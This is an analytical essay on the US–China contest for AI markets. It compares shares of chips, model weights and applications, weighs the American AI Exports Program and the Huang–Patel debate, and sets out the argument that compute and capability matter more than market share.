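# Whether a Country's AI Market Share Matters: Chips, Model Weights and Applications as Things to Compete Over

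## Chips, model weights and applications, and how a share of each is measured

Governments, chiefly those of the United States and China, compete for AI markets by trying to get the rest of the world to buy and use their own firms' AI. In July 2025 President Trump ordered diplomatic and financial support for groups of American companies that sell chips, models and software abroad as a single package. A month later China's State Council endorsed publishing Chinese models for anyone to download, and President Xi Jinping did so again in July 2026. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a study by the research firm Rhodium Group, describes the Chinese aim as making Chinese models the default base on which other countries build their software.

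Officials and company heads often judge the AI contest by market share and say that the country whose technology most of the world uses has won. That claim is hard to assess because an AI product depends on several layers, together called the AI stack (energy, chips, data centres, models and applications), and a country can lead in one layer while trailing in another. In the summer of 2026, American and allied firms had more than nine-tenths of visits to the most popular AI websites, while Chinese developers had about two-thirds of the text passing through one large marketplace for models.

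Most of the argument about AI market share concerns chips, models and applications. Goujon and colleagues think this list is too short. They count eight layers, including refined minerals, telecoms equipment and connected devices, and argue that focusing on the usual three makes the United States look stronger than it is. They have a point about overall national strength. But people who claim that market share matters are talking about these three, which differ in ways that determine what a share of each is worth.

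### Three different goods

An AI chip, or accelerator, does the arithmetic of training (building a model from data) and inference (running the finished model for users). Its processing power is called compute. While one customer's job fills a chip, nobody else can use that capacity, and adding more requires manufacturing more chips in factories that take years to build. Since 2020, Chinese firms have progressively lost access to foreign factories for AI chips covered by export controls, which are laws that require a licence to send certain goods to foreign buyers. According to Goujon and colleagues, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC now has more than eleven times as much manufacturing capacity in its generations finer than 7 nanometres as the Chinese firms Huawei and SMIC have at 7 nanometres, the most advanced level they produce in quantity. A buyer who loses a chip supplier therefore faces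 a long wait. The seller or its government can refuse the next shipment, but chips already delivered keep working.

A trained model is a file of numbers, called weights. Anyone with the file and enough chips can run the model. Training it costs a fortune, but copying the file costs almost nothing. Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion weights. At two bytes each, they take up less than six terabytes, which fits on one large hard drive.

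The owner of a closed model keeps the weights private and sells access to the model over the internet, which it can cut off at any time. Once a developer publishes the weights of an open model, it cannot take them back. Goujon and colleagues report that this is a large part of why open weights appeal to governments that fear a cut-off. However, publishing one version does not commit a developer to releasing the next on the same terms. Some Chinese developers have already moved to licences that require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms, and any developer can stop publishing its weights.

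An application is the product a person uses directly, such as a chatbot, a coding tool or a shopping assistant. Competitors can copy its features quickly, but they have more trouble winning over its users, who have formed habits, stored years of records in it, or found it already installed on their phone or in their office software. These things raise the switching cost, which is the money, time and risk involved in changing supplier. The switching cost is far higher for a hospital whose patient files are in one vendor's system than for a person with a free chatbot account.

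### How many suppliers each layer has

The number of alternatives differs too, and Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, has put the layers on one scale. Akimitsu, an economist at the State University of New York, uses the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, the measure that competition authorities apply to mergers. Take each supplier's share of the market, square it, add up the squares and multiply by 10,000:

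HHI = 10,000 × (s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …)

A monopoly scores 10,000 and four equal firms score 2,500. Dividing 10,000 by the score gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score. American agencies treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated. Akimitsu leaves out the squares of small suppliers' shares when a source lumps those suppliers together, so the true scores can only be higher.

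As of July 2026, the use of frontier models, the most capable ones, scored about 1,150, equivalent to nearly nine equal suppliers. Cloud computing scored 1,410. The steps of making a chip scored higher. Design software scored 2,030, and high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor, scored 4,174, with three firms making it. Advanced packaging, where TSMC has a share of about 90 percent, scored 8,100. The machines that print the finest circuits scored the maximum of 10,000 because only the Dutch company ASML builds them. Further up the supply chain, China produces 99 percent of the world's primary gallium, for a score of 9,804. Akimitsu gives no index for finished AI accelerators, only the share of about 86 percent held by the leading firm, the American chip designer Nvidia. That share alone puts the score at 7,400 or more.

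The low score for models may understate concentration. It is based on traffic through OpenRouter, a marketplace that lets developers reach many companies' models through one connection, and people who sign up for such a service are the most inclined to shop around. Visits to AI websites roughly suggest that applications are a good deal more concentrated than models. In the June 2026 ranking that Goujon and colleagues use, ChatGPT had about 5.6 billion visits and Microsoft's Bing about 3.7 billion, out of some 16 billion for the top twenty sites. Those two alone contribute roughly 1,700 points to the score for applications.

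The concentration score for organisations that produce frontier models stays near 500, but when the same models are grouped by their makers' country, it rises from about 2,977 in 2023 to about 5,539 in 2026. The 2026 score is equivalent to fewer than two countries with equal shares, though it covers only 23 models released through July. In 2025 Chinese organisations released 79 of the 164 models in the sample and American ones 68. A buyer can therefore choose among many firms, but in practice they come from two countries. In chips, by contrast, one American firm dominates sales of the finished product but depends on factories in Taiwan, memory largely from South Korea and machines from the Netherlands, so "the American share" is really the combined share of several allied countries.

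| | AI chips | Model weights | Applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | Needs a factory | Almost free for anyone with the file | Features are easy to imitate, a user base is hard to win |
| Withholding | Seller or its government can refuse new sales | Closed: owner can end access. Open: impossible once published | Owner can close accounts or leave a country |
| Time to replace | Years | Often short, where a comparable model exists | Minutes for a plain chatbot, far longer where records and routines depend on it |
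| Suppliers | One firm with about 86 percent | About a dozen developers of some size, none with a fifth of OpenRouter traffic | Very many, with ChatGPT far ahead of the rest |

### Six measures and one clinic

A clinic in Nairobi might use an assistant, made by a Kenyan company, that drafts patient notes. The assistant might use a Chinese open-weight model, which an American inference provider (a company that runs models, often other people's, and sells access to them) runs on Nvidia chips in a data centre in the United States. Real products also combine work from different countries. The American coding tool Cursor offers a model named Composer 2.5. *How the AI arms race moved from smart models to full-stack infrastructure* (TechTalks, 2026) reports that Cursor's developer made it by further training the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.5 on data from Cursor's users. SpaceX bought the developer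 in June 2026 for $60 billion in stock.

Which country has the clinic's custom? The chip and token figures below come from Akimitsu, the others from Goujon and colleagues.

| Measure | United States | China | Date and base | The clinic counts for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI chip sales | About 86%, Nvidia alone | Some of the other 14% | 2025 | United States |
| Installed compute | 75% | 15% | April 2025 | United States |
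| Downloads of weights | 31% | 41% | Hugging Face, 2025 | China |
| Tokens | 33% | 66% | OpenRouter, July 2026 | China, if OpenRouter carries the traffic |
| Monthly application users | Over 1.4 billion | About 1.3 billion | Top 20 AI apps, June 2026 | Kenya, but far too small for the top 20 |
| Site visits | Over 15 billion, with allies | About 1 billion | Top 20 AI websites, June 2026 | Nobody |

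Analysts usually measure chip sales by revenue, which counts a purchase once, in the year it happens, and does not count the chip's later use. Revenue also gives an expensive chip more weight than a cheap one, and it credits the designer with work that others did. No equally reliable share is available for China, so the comparison has to use output. Nvidia shipped 6 million Blackwell chips in the four quarters ending with the third quarter of 2025. Goujon and colleagues estimate that China could make the processor part of between 1.2 million and over 6 million Huawei Ascend chips in 2027, but they expect a shortage of Chinese high-bandwidth memory to keep the number of finished chips lower.

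Installed compute measures the chips in a country's data centres, whoever made them. The 75 and 15 percent figures are estimates by the research group Epoch AI and are more than a year and a half old. The gap has probably grown since, because American firms' lead over Chinese ones in data centre spending rose from five to one in 2022 and 2023 to ten to one in 2025. The measure counts chips by location, which is a poor guide to who uses them or whose models they run. Chinese developers rent servers abroad, and American data centres, like the one in the clinic's case, run Chinese models.

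Downloads are the easiest measure to misread. On Hugging Face, the main public library of model weights, Chinese models had more than 2 billion downloads in 2025 and American models had about 1.6 billion. Alibaba's Qwen family alone accounted for over 1.4 billion. The count covers only downloads within a year of a model's release. More seriously, it leaves out closed models, which include the strongest American products. Downloads also don't measure how much a model is used. The clinic's inference provider may download a file once and serve thousands of customers from it, while a programmer's automated test may download the same file every night for no customers at all.

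Tokens, the small pieces of text in which the industry counts and prices model use, come closer to measuring actual work. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter for 30th Straight Week* (2026) gives figures for the platform's nine most used models in the week to 22 November. The Chinese models among them accounted for 111 trillion tokens, almost six times the American models' 19 trillion. The platform's total that week was 210 trillion, so these Chinese models had 53 percent of it and the American ones 9 percent. The remaining 38 percent went to models outside the top nine, which the figures don't break down by country. The Chinese position is clearer among open-weight models, where seven of the ten most used developers are Chinese and together have 83 percent of the traffic, according to *OpenRouter年度报告* (2026) by the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技.

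A token is also an uneven unit of measurement. OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026) covers 3.13 quadrillion tokens, and most of the recent ones come from agents, programs that call a model repeatedly to complete a task. At each step, an agent typically resends its earlier instructions, files and results. In October 2026 the average agent request contained 86,200 tokens, compared with about 3,500 for a request from a human user. In November agents accounted for 79 percent of tokens but only 21 percent of requests. Much of the volume is therefore repeated text, which is billed at a steep discount. A new input token costs nearly eight times as much as one the provider has kept in temporary storage, and an output token costs 28 times as much as a stored one.

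Ranking by spending gives a different result. Open-weight models handled 78 percent of OpenRouter's tokens in the last full week of November, but closed models took nearly three-quarters of spending, which implies that customers pay between seven and ten times as much per token for closed models. *Chinas Große Sprachmodelle bauen ihren Vorsprung bei der API-Nutzung aus* (陈, 2026) reports that in software implementation, the platform's largest category of spending, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 took 22 percent and the leading Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, took 10.1 percent. Spending on a model can also differ from what its developer earns. A ranking by model would count the clinic's fees as China's, though the American provider collects them and the Chinese developer may receive nothing.

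OpenRouter is also only one marketplace, and its figures leave out developers' direct sales, the big cloud platforms, companies' own servers and every consumer application. A blog post, *China's AI Models Just Overtook the US in Usage*, quotes Liu Liehong of China's National Data Administration, who put consumption inside China above 140 trillion tokens a day in March 2026. OpenRouter's volume for the last full week of November was 250 trillion tokens, less than two days of consumption at that rate.

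American and Chinese applications have nearly equal total numbers of users, mostly because of China's size. ChatGPT had almost 995 million monthly users in June 2026, and ByteDance's Doubao, in second place, had 324 million. Goujon and colleagues note that people use the Chinese applications largely in China and in some emerging markets. Adding up the users of each application also counts a person who uses three of them three times. Measuring what the rest of the world uses would require figures that exclude both home markets, which the June totals do not separate out.

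### The RAND study of website traffic

The best evidence by country comes from website visits. *U.S.-China Competition for Artificial Intelligence Markets* (Wang and Siler-Evans, 2026) tracks monthly visits from 135 countries to seven American and thirteen Chinese chatbot services between April 2024 and August 2025. Wang and Siler-Evans, who work at the American research organisation RAND, took their data from Similarweb, which estimates web traffic from a sample of devices. They included only services with a major company behind them, more than a million visits a month, and a model among the hundred best on Hugging Face. Similarweb does not disclose its sampling method, so they could not check the estimates for bias.

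Monthly visits to all the services together rose from 2.4 billion to nearly 8.2 billion over the period. American services had about 93 percent of visits in August 2025. On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to the leading American ones. Visits to Chinese services rose from 136 million in December to 763 million in February, and their share of the world total rose from 3 to 13 percent. Wang and Siler-Evans found no sign that DeepSeek had taken its visitors from other Chinese services, and American traffic also kept growing. By August the Chinese share had fallen back to roughly 6 percent, because Chinese traffic had declined while American traffic continued to rise.

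The Chinese share rose in all 135 countries, but by very different amounts. It went from 5.1 to 35.3 percent in Yemen and from 0.4 to 4.4 percent in the United States, and it passed 20 percent in eleven countries and 10 percent in thirty. Gains were largest in developing countries and in those with close ties to China. Before R1, a country's income had no visible relation to its use of Chinese services. Afterwards, poorer countries used them more, with a correlation of −0.25 between income and use. The relation remained after controlling for earlier use and type of political regime, but it was weak, accounting for about 6 percent of the variation between countries.

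Wang and Siler-Evans then looked for reasons. Developers paid between a sixth and a quarter as much for Chinese models as for American ones, but about 98 percent of ChatGPT's users paid nothing, so the price difference affected few of them. Chinese services had nearly caught up in the number of languages they claimed to support. Chinese embassies had announced more cooperation on AI than American embassies had, 401 announcements against 304, but the two researchers doubt that embassies influence which chatbot people choose. They conclude that Chinese services had attracted few users because their models weren't capable enough, and that users came once R1 was good enough. This may well be right, but they reached it by ruling out other explanations and didn't test visits against any measure of how capable the models were.

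Wang and Siler-Evans acknowledge that the study also leaves out three kinds of use. The first is phone applications, a moderate gap, since about 15 percent of Claude's users came that way. A bigger gap is access through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program call a model directly and brought in about 85 percent of Anthropic's revenue. The third is self-hosting. A company that downloads DeepSeek's weights and runs them on its own machines never opens DeepSeek's website, so Similarweb doesn't record its use. Most leading American models are closed and can't be hosted by outsiders, so leaving out self-hosting makes the Chinese share look smaller than it is, though it is unclear by how much. Wang and Siler-Evans cite a post suggesting that American and Chinese models were about level on Ollama, a popular tool for running models locally, but it is weak evidence because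 it is dated May 2024, eight months before R1 existed.

The Nairobi clinic's use of AI goes uncounted for the same reason. Its nurses use a Kenyan application that calls an American provider, which adds no visits to any of the twenty services in the study.

The omission seemed tolerable in the summer of 2025. Wang and Siler-Evans checked their result against OpenRouter, where Chinese models then had about 16 percent of tokens, and judged that the two sources roughly agreed. By July 2026, however, the Chinese share on OpenRouter had reached 66 percent, while in June Chinese sites still drew only about 6 percent of visits to the top twenty AI websites. The two website counts cover different lists of sites, and the later one includes Bing, which many people visit for ordinary search, but the gap is too wide for these differences to explain. People who use chatbots in a browser have largely stayed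 with American products, while many developers who pay by the token to use models in their software have switched to Chinese ones, at least on OpenRouter.

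## The case that the largest AI ecosystem wins

In the introduction to its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the Trump administration argued that whoever has "the largest AI ecosystem will set global AI standards" and gain broad economic and military benefits. The passage appears in *Noteworthy* (2025), an edition of the plan with comments by researchers at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) in Washington. An ecosystem here means a technology together with the developers, suppliers and customers who have organised their work around it.

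Officials then tied the claim to market share. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, described the race as one to have most of the world using American chips, models and applications, and said that "the metric is market share" (Axios, *How the White House defines the AI race with China*, 2025). David Sacks, the investor who was then President Trump's AI "czar", said he would call it winning if American technology made up 80 percent of global compute in five years (MeriTalk, *Sacks Lays Out How US Can Win AI Race, Warns of Repercussions*). If Huawei had the 80 percent instead, he said, the United States would have done something very wrong (Washington Examiner, *White House AI czar says US must outcompete China in technology innovation*).

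The United States had arguably already passed Sacks's mark in chips through Nvidia's sales alone. He and others who hold this view argue mainly about how a country keeps such a lead and how it could lose one.

### The American AI Exports Program

Trump signed his export order the day the AI Action Plan came out. The White House's *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (2025) lists worldwide adoption of American "technologies, standards, and governance models" among the order's aims. In the plan, reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), officials proposed selling the full stack to every country willing to join an American AI alliance. They warned that countries that received no offer would turn to America's rivals. They also wanted to deny advanced chips to adversaries, so the market they had in mind did not include China.

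The International Trade Administration, in *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026), invited groups of companies to apply between April and June 2026. Each group had to be led by an American company and offer hardware, data services, models, security and applications. Firms from "countries of concern", a legal category that includes China, could not take part, and no package could contain a Chinese open-weight model, even one run by an American firm. It is unclear whether this rule would exclude Cursor's Composer 2.5, which has a Chinese base model.

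The agency also presumes that a package's content serves the national interest if at least 51 percent of the hardware's value comes from manufacturing in the United States. This test is awkward for chips made in Taiwan with Korean memory, but the agency can waive it.

In return, American diplomats present the chosen packages to foreign buyers, and the groups get faster export licence reviews and referrals to federal lenders. The agency does not guarantee any group a licence, a loan or a customer.

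Companies were keen to join. The International Trade Administration (2026) reported 78 applications in July. The news agency IANS (2026) reported in *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* that Commerce official David Fogel called this three times the expected number, and that officials worried about having too few staff. The department had intended to decide within 60 days of receiving a complete application. It named the first 33 groups on 16 November, four and a half months after the deadline.

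By then it had renamed the scheme the American SI Exports Program, with SI standing for "Super Intelligence" (Stan, *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*, 2026). Nineteen companies, including Microsoft and IBM, lead the 33 groups. Prokerala's *Indian American-led firms in US AI export push* (2026) points out that selection brings government support but no export contract. The programme had therefore delivered only offers by late 2026. A second route opened on 30 November for groups that have a particular deal in view and need to supply only the layers it calls for.

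Even a sale from the catalogue would not prove that the programme works, because the programme could approve deals that companies would have pursued anyway, as Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) warn in *It's Not Too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*. But it does target the buyers whom diplomacy is most likely to reach. Wang and Siler-Evans doubt that diplomacy affects ordinary chatbot users, but they accept that it may matter for agreements between governments and for large corporate deals.

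Foreign governments already worry about depending on American cloud companies, and Vivek Chilukuri of CNAS argues that selling to them while publicly seeking "dominance" gives them a reason to look elsewhere.

### From one sale to a lasting lead

Suppose a telecoms company in Jakarta buys a thousand Nvidia chips and rents them to local firms. On the ecosystem view, the purchase starts a chain of effects worth far more than the chips cost.

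The chips attract developers. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argues that developers most want a large installed base, meaning many machines that can run the same program. Several hundred million Nvidia graphics processors are in use, including in every major cloud, so a programmer in Jakarta who learns Nvidia's tools can sell their work almost anywhere.

Those developers then write software for Nvidia's hardware using CUDA, the company's platform for programming its chips. Some write kernels, small programs that control exactly how a chip carries out one operation. A kernel tuned to one chip's memory and timing may run slowly on another maker's chip, or not at all. Huang adds that CUDA is well tested, so when a program fails, its author can assume the mistake is in the new code rather than in CUDA.

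The accumulated software makes leaving expensive. A buyer has a financial reason to change supplier only if

number of chips × saving per chip > cost of rewriting, testing and retraining

If a rival's chips save the Jakarta company $3,000 each and the move costs $5 million, buying a thousand chips saves only $3 million and the company stays with Nvidia. A cloud giant buying 100,000 chips would save $300 million and could easily afford the move. Lock-in is therefore strongest for small buyers. This fits the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel's observation in *Jensen Huang*, an April 2026 interview, that about 60 percent of Nvidia's revenue comes from five very large cloud companies, which have the engineers to write their own kernels. Most of the export programme's likely customers don't have such engineers.

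A platform becomes a standard when developers get used to building on it. Once most AI software is written for CUDA, a new chipmaker has to imitate CUDA or persuade developers to rewrite their software. Sacks compares this to an app store, where having the most apps attracts users, who in turn draw developers to make more apps.

Sales also pay for the next generation of chips. Patel reads Nvidia's filings as promising its suppliers almost $100 billion in purchases, and Huang says the suppliers expand their factories because they trust Nvidia to sell what they make. During a shortage, future chips depend less on sales in any one country, because Nvidia can sell most of those chips elsewhere. Huang himself says that demand currently exceeds supply.

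Finally, winning a customer also weakens the leader's rivals. Huawei does not get the Jakarta company's money or its programmers, so it has less to attract the next customer with. Because each turn of this loop makes the next one easier, people who hold this view think moving early is very important. In Fox Business' *Trump's top tech expert warns US can't get complacent in AI competition*, Sacks urged American firms to saturate global demand "while we have this market to ourselves".

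### Huang's case for selling in China

Huang would extend the same reasoning to China. He told Patel that the United States has to succeed in all five layers of the AI stack. He thinks applications matter most, because the society that uses AI most will gain most from it. He objects that export controls make chipmakers give up an entire market to benefit companies that make models.

He says that market makes up about 40 percent of the world's technology industry and has half of all AI developers. He gave no source for the second figure, and in the same conversation he credited China with half of the world's AI researchers, a much smaller group than developers. Anyone checking the claim would first have to decide who counts as an AI developer.

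Chinese developers publish more open-weight models than anyone else, and Huang says they have so far built them on Nvidia's chips. He fears that without access to those chips, they will tune their models for Huawei's. Buyers in India, Africa, the Middle East and Southeast Asia who download the models would then order Huawei hardware because the models would run best on it. On this argument, a country's share of models matters largely because it can lead to a larger share of chips.

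Patel doubted that the effect would be so strong, since Anthropic runs its models on chips from Nvidia, Google and Amazon. Huang replied that moving a model to different chips takes a lot of work, and that buyers in poorer countries want one that performs well without extra tuning. Both can be right, because Anthropic can spread the cost of that work over an enormous business and the company in Jakarta cannot. However, somebody else could do the work once and publish the result for everyone.

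Patel also pointed out that Tesla and Apple sold excellent products in China for years without locking anyone in, and that Chinese carmakers and phone makers now dominate there. Huang answered, "We are not a car." He argued that drivers can change brands with their next purchase, while users stay with a computing platform. He cited x86 and ARM, the sets of basic commands built into the processors of most personal computers and most phones. Programs compiled for one do not run directly on the other, and both have lasted for decades.

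The history of x86 and ARM is less one-sided than Huang suggests. x86 kept its lead in personal computers but never gained one in phones, where ARM was established first. Starting in 2020, Apple moved its Macs from x86 to ARM in about three years, helped by its control of both the machines and their operating system. Platforms seem to retain scattered users much better than they retain a single powerful decision-maker.

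That matters for China, where the state may be making the decision. Huang says export controls have already pushed Chinese AI towards domestic chips, and that Nvidia has lost most of its share there as a result. If a national industry can start to leave within a few years, governments can overcome the stickiness his argument depends on. Patel also challenged Huang for seeming to hold both that China needs Nvidia's better chips and that it will manage without them. Huang saw no contradiction, because buyers who cannot get the better product take the one they can get.

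They also disagreed about whether Chinese chips could compete abroad while China's factories remain at 7 nanometres. Huang said that transistors improved by about 75 percent between Nvidia's last two chip generations, but design and software made the chips 50 times better. If that is right, an older factory handicaps Huawei less than its critics assume, but Huawei also needs to match two decades of Nvidia's software work, which is the advantage Huang says the United States should protect.

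Huang wants some limits on sales and would give American customers the newest chips first. Patel's main objection is that more chips would give a rival dangerous capabilities sooner, which reflects a competing view of what the race is about.

### Sacks's case for selling older chips

Sacks makes a narrower argument in *David Sacks, President Trump's Czar On AI*, a December 2025 interview with the radio host Hewitt (2025). He argues that the United States should keep its leading chips from China but sell it older ones such as Nvidia's H200, because each sale takes revenue that Huawei could have spent on expanding and keeps some of China's several hundred thousand AI developers on CUDA. If Huawei gets China, the world's second-largest chip market, to itself, Sacks expects it to grow large enough to export cheap chips worldwide.

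The revenue argument does not depend on lock-in, because Huawei loses the money Chinese buyers spend on H200s even if they can switch freely. But it does depend on Huawei having more chips to sell. If a memory shortage already limits its output, as the Rhodium Group's researchers expect, Huawei can sell everything it makes, and Nvidia's sales add to China's total supply of chips without reducing Huawei's income.

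The policy also depends on Beijing letting the chips in. Sacks told Hewitt that, according to press reports, Beijing was refusing to because it wanted independence in semiconductors, and was in effect giving Huawei a huge subsidy. He took this as a sign that Chinese officials reason about chips the same way he does. If so, the policy has a built-in weakness, because a government that understands the purpose of the sales has good reason to block them. Sacks has since given up the czar's title and now co-chairs the President's council of science advisers. He still calls for a "pro-export vision" in Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026).

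### The telecoms precedent

When Sacks warns of a world with "Huawei everywhere", in remarks quoted by CIO Dive, he is recalling an earlier contest over mobile networks. In the 2010s Huawei became the largest maker of network equipment by selling capable products cheaply, often with loans from Chinese state banks. American officials later pressed allies to keep it out of their 5G mobile networks for fear of spying and sabotage, but had no large American supplier to offer instead. Lucent, once the biggest, had merged with the French company Alcatel in 2006, and the main alternatives were Ericsson of Sweden and Nokia of Finland. In 2020 Britain ordered its operators to remove Huawei's 5G equipment by the end of 2027.

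Huang told Patel that policies like today's export controls had driven the American telecoms industry out of most of the world. He gave no details, and the usual explanation for the decline of Lucent, the American equipment maker, is the collapse in telecoms spending after 2000. The episode is better evidence that losing a domestic supplier harms a country than that export controls cause the loss.

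Like 5G equipment, AI chips are expensive, stay in place for years and need the maker's software updates, and cheap state loans can decide a sale in a poorer country. Chips are harder to switch away from in one respect. Network equipment follows international standards, so any maker's phone works on any maker's network, whereas CUDA, the software platform used to program Nvidia's chips, belongs to Nvidia.

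The comparison is weaker in other respects. Huawei had plenty of network equipment to export, but it is short of AI chips even for China. The United States had no major supplier when the 5G dispute began, but it entered this one with the dominant firm. The precedent hardly applies to open-weight models. Britain needed years to replace masts and cabinets across the country, while a company that runs a Chinese model on its own servers can load a different file and check that its product works with the new model.

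### Open models and soft power

Some analysts apply the ecosystem argument to models that earn their makers little or nothing. They argue that these models give a country soft power, the ability to influence others by attraction instead of force or payment. Daniels and Dohmen (2026), in *Open Models, Soft Power, and the Spectrum of U.S.-China Artificial Intelligence Competition*, published by RAND, compare the American and Chinese AI action plans and find that both call for open models, which is a change of direction for the United States. They argue that Washington can counter the influence China hopes to gain only by supporting open models more strongly, adjusting export controls and encouraging firms to use permissive licences.

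Chinese models attract countries partly because they offer protection from a cut-off. According to CEPA's *Why China's Open Source Message Wins*, they are also cheaper, and a country can adapt them to its own languages. Gardels, in *China's Open AI Models Are Advancing Its Global Soft Power*, reports that Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google Brain and former chief scientist at the Chinese company Baidu, worries that America's mostly closed models compare badly on price and adaptability. The Trump administration accepted part of this reasoning in its 2025 Action Plan, writing that open models could become global standards in some areas of business and research and therefore have "geostrategic value".

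Several links in this chain are missing for open models, however. A free download brings in no revenue for the next model, and the user can later replace it with a competitor's. The country of origin may still gain developers' familiarity with its model family, some influence over technical conventions, and goodwill. Goodwill is the hardest of these to observe, because nobody can tell from download figures whether a ministry that uses Alibaba's Qwen has become any friendlier to Beijing. Open models are attractive because nobody can take them away, but that also limits what their country of origin can demand in return.

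### Which links can be tested

Each step in the argument is a factual claim that evidence could count against, but whether the United States ought to lead is a question of values.

| Link | Factual claim | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Sales bring in developers | Where a country's chips sell, more programmers learn its tools | Programmers choose tools regardless of which chips their country buys |
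| Developers write for that hardware | A model tuned for one maker's chips runs clearly worse on others | Modest extra work brings speed and cost level |
| Software raises the cost of leaving | Buyers stay when a rival offers better value | Large customers or whole countries move within a few years |
| Standards follow | The supplier with the largest share sets the conventions that others adopt | Common conventions emerge that favour no supplier |
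| Revenue pays for the next generation | Losing a foreign market reduces spending on new chips | Other customers buy everything the company can make |
| Rivals lose what the leader gains | An Nvidia sale in China replaces a Huawei sale | Huawei sells its full output either way |
| Open models lead to chip sales | Countries that adopt Chinese models go on to buy Chinese chips | They run the models on American chips |
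| Open models bring influence | Governments that adopt a country's models move closer to its positions | Their positions stay the same, or changed before they adopted the models |

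## The case that capability and computing power decide

Patel's main objection to Huang is that more chips would give a rival dangerous capabilities sooner. This objection reflects the view that market share is the wrong measure, and that a country gains its advantage by having more capable models earlier than its rivals and more compute to run them on. On this view, a chip sale can leave the seller's country worse off, because it increases the buyer's compute as well as the seller's market share.

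Dario Amodei, who heads the American developer Anthropic, is the best-known advocate of this view. In January 2026, as President Trump was easing the ban on advanced chip exports to let Nvidia sell its H200 to China, Amodei called such sales "crazy" in an interview (Bloomberg, *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’*, 2026). His essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, from the same month, rejects the claim that America wins by spreading its technology around the world. He compares this to arming North Korea with nuclear missiles and then taking pride that Boeing made the casings.

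His point is that who made a component matters far less than what the buyer can do with the finished product. The comparison is unfair in one way, because a warhead has no civilian use and most AI chips do civilian work. Patel offered Huang a closer comparison, enriched uranium, which can fuel a power station or a bomb. Huang rejected that too, because China can make chips itself.

Amodei fears an AI that is better than a Nobel laureate in most fields, can work alone for weeks, and runs in millions of copies. A government that had such a system to itself could direct swarms of armed drones or read a whole population's messages to find its critics. He worries most about the Chinese Communist Party, because China is second in AI and already runs a surveillance state, though he also wants firm limits on what democracies do with the technology. He thinks other countries could defend themselves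 only with AI of comparable strength, so each side's AI capability matters relative to the other's.

Amodei has a commercial interest here, since Anthropic competes with Chinese developers who are short of chips. But he was also attacking Nvidia, which is a major investor in Anthropic, as Semafor's *Anthropic* (2026) points out.

### What one more chip adds

Huang accused Patel of arguing as if America would lose everything once China had any compute at all. Patel replied that his argument didn't depend on such a threshold, because "any marginal compute is helpful". A developer can use an extra chip to train a better model or to run more copies of one it already has.

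The first use rests on scaling laws, the finding that models improve steadily as developers put more compute into training them. Amodei, in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, an essay from January 2025, gives an invented example in which a model that costs $1 million to train solves 20 percent of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40 percent and a $100 million model 60 percent. Those three points lie on the line

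score = 20 + 20 × log₁₀(training cost in millions of dollars)

On this line, every doubling of compute adds about 6 points, however much the developer already has, so each extra unit adds less than the one before but always adds something. A shipment of ten units adds about 6 points for a country that had ten, while a country that gives up ten of its hundred units loses less than 1 point.

Returns diminish much less when a developer uses chips to run a finished model, since twice as many chips can run about twice as many copies. Patel said a million copies of an AI hacker are far more dangerous than a thousand. So even if China already had enough compute to train a particular model, more chips would still let it do more with that model.

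### What a lead of months is worth

Patel's example was Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic announced in April 2026 but withheld from the public because it was so good at finding software flaws. It had found thousands of serious ones, in every major operating system and browser. Many were zero-days, flaws unknown to the people responsible for fixing them.

Anthropic gave selected companies early access so that they could find and fix flaws in their own software. According to Patel, American developers reached this level first because they had more compute, and the lead gave defenders about a month to prepare before general release. If a Chinese developer had got there first and used the model widely, attackers would have had a list of flaws that defenders lacked.

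The value of such a lead depends on how fast defenders work. A fix protects only the machines whose owners install it. A month is long enough to fix a browser that updates itself overnight, but probably not a hospital scanner that nobody has updated in years. The lead also helps only if the company that holds it uses it for defence, as Anthropic did.

Amodei thinks hacking is one of the more manageable dangers, because there is some hope that defence can keep pace with attack. He wants democracies to have a lead for two other reasons. Each generation of AI can help build the next, so whoever is ahead when that process takes hold may extend their lead. A lead also gives democracies time to build powerful systems more carefully without an authoritarian state overtaking them. He doesn't expect export controls to provide more than a few years, because China will eventually make its own chips.

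These two reasons conflict, because a country that uses its lead to go slowly gives up some of it, and one that races to make its lead permanent has no time for care. Amodei proposes making the lead large enough to allow some of both, which is why he emphasizes chips so heavily.

### The arithmetic of a sale

Suppose country A would install 100 units of compute this year and country B would install 10, all from its own factories. This ratio matches the estimates Patel cited for American and Chinese chip output. B's figure is low partly because export controls also cover the machines that make advanced chips. Smith (2026), in *Scoring the Jensen-Dwarkesh debate*, observes that hardly anyone disputes those controls and the argument is over whether to sell finished chips.

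Now A sells B 10 units. The effect depends on two fractions. The first, s, is the part of the sale that displaces B's own chips, meaning compute that B would otherwise have made and installed. The second, d, is the part that A would otherwise have installed at home. The ratio of A's compute to B's becomes

(100 − 10d) / (10 + 10(1 − s))

| Displaces B's own chips (s) | Taken from A's own use (d) | Ratio of A's compute to B's | A's share of B's market |
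|---|---|---|---|
| No sale | No sale | 10 | 0% |
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 50% |
| 0 | 1 | 4.5 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 0 | 6.7 | 67% |
| 1 | 0 | 10 | 100% |
| 1 | 1 | 9 | 100% |

A's share of B's market rises from nothing to at least half in all five sales, so each would count as a success by market share. By the ratio, four would count as losses and the other as a draw.

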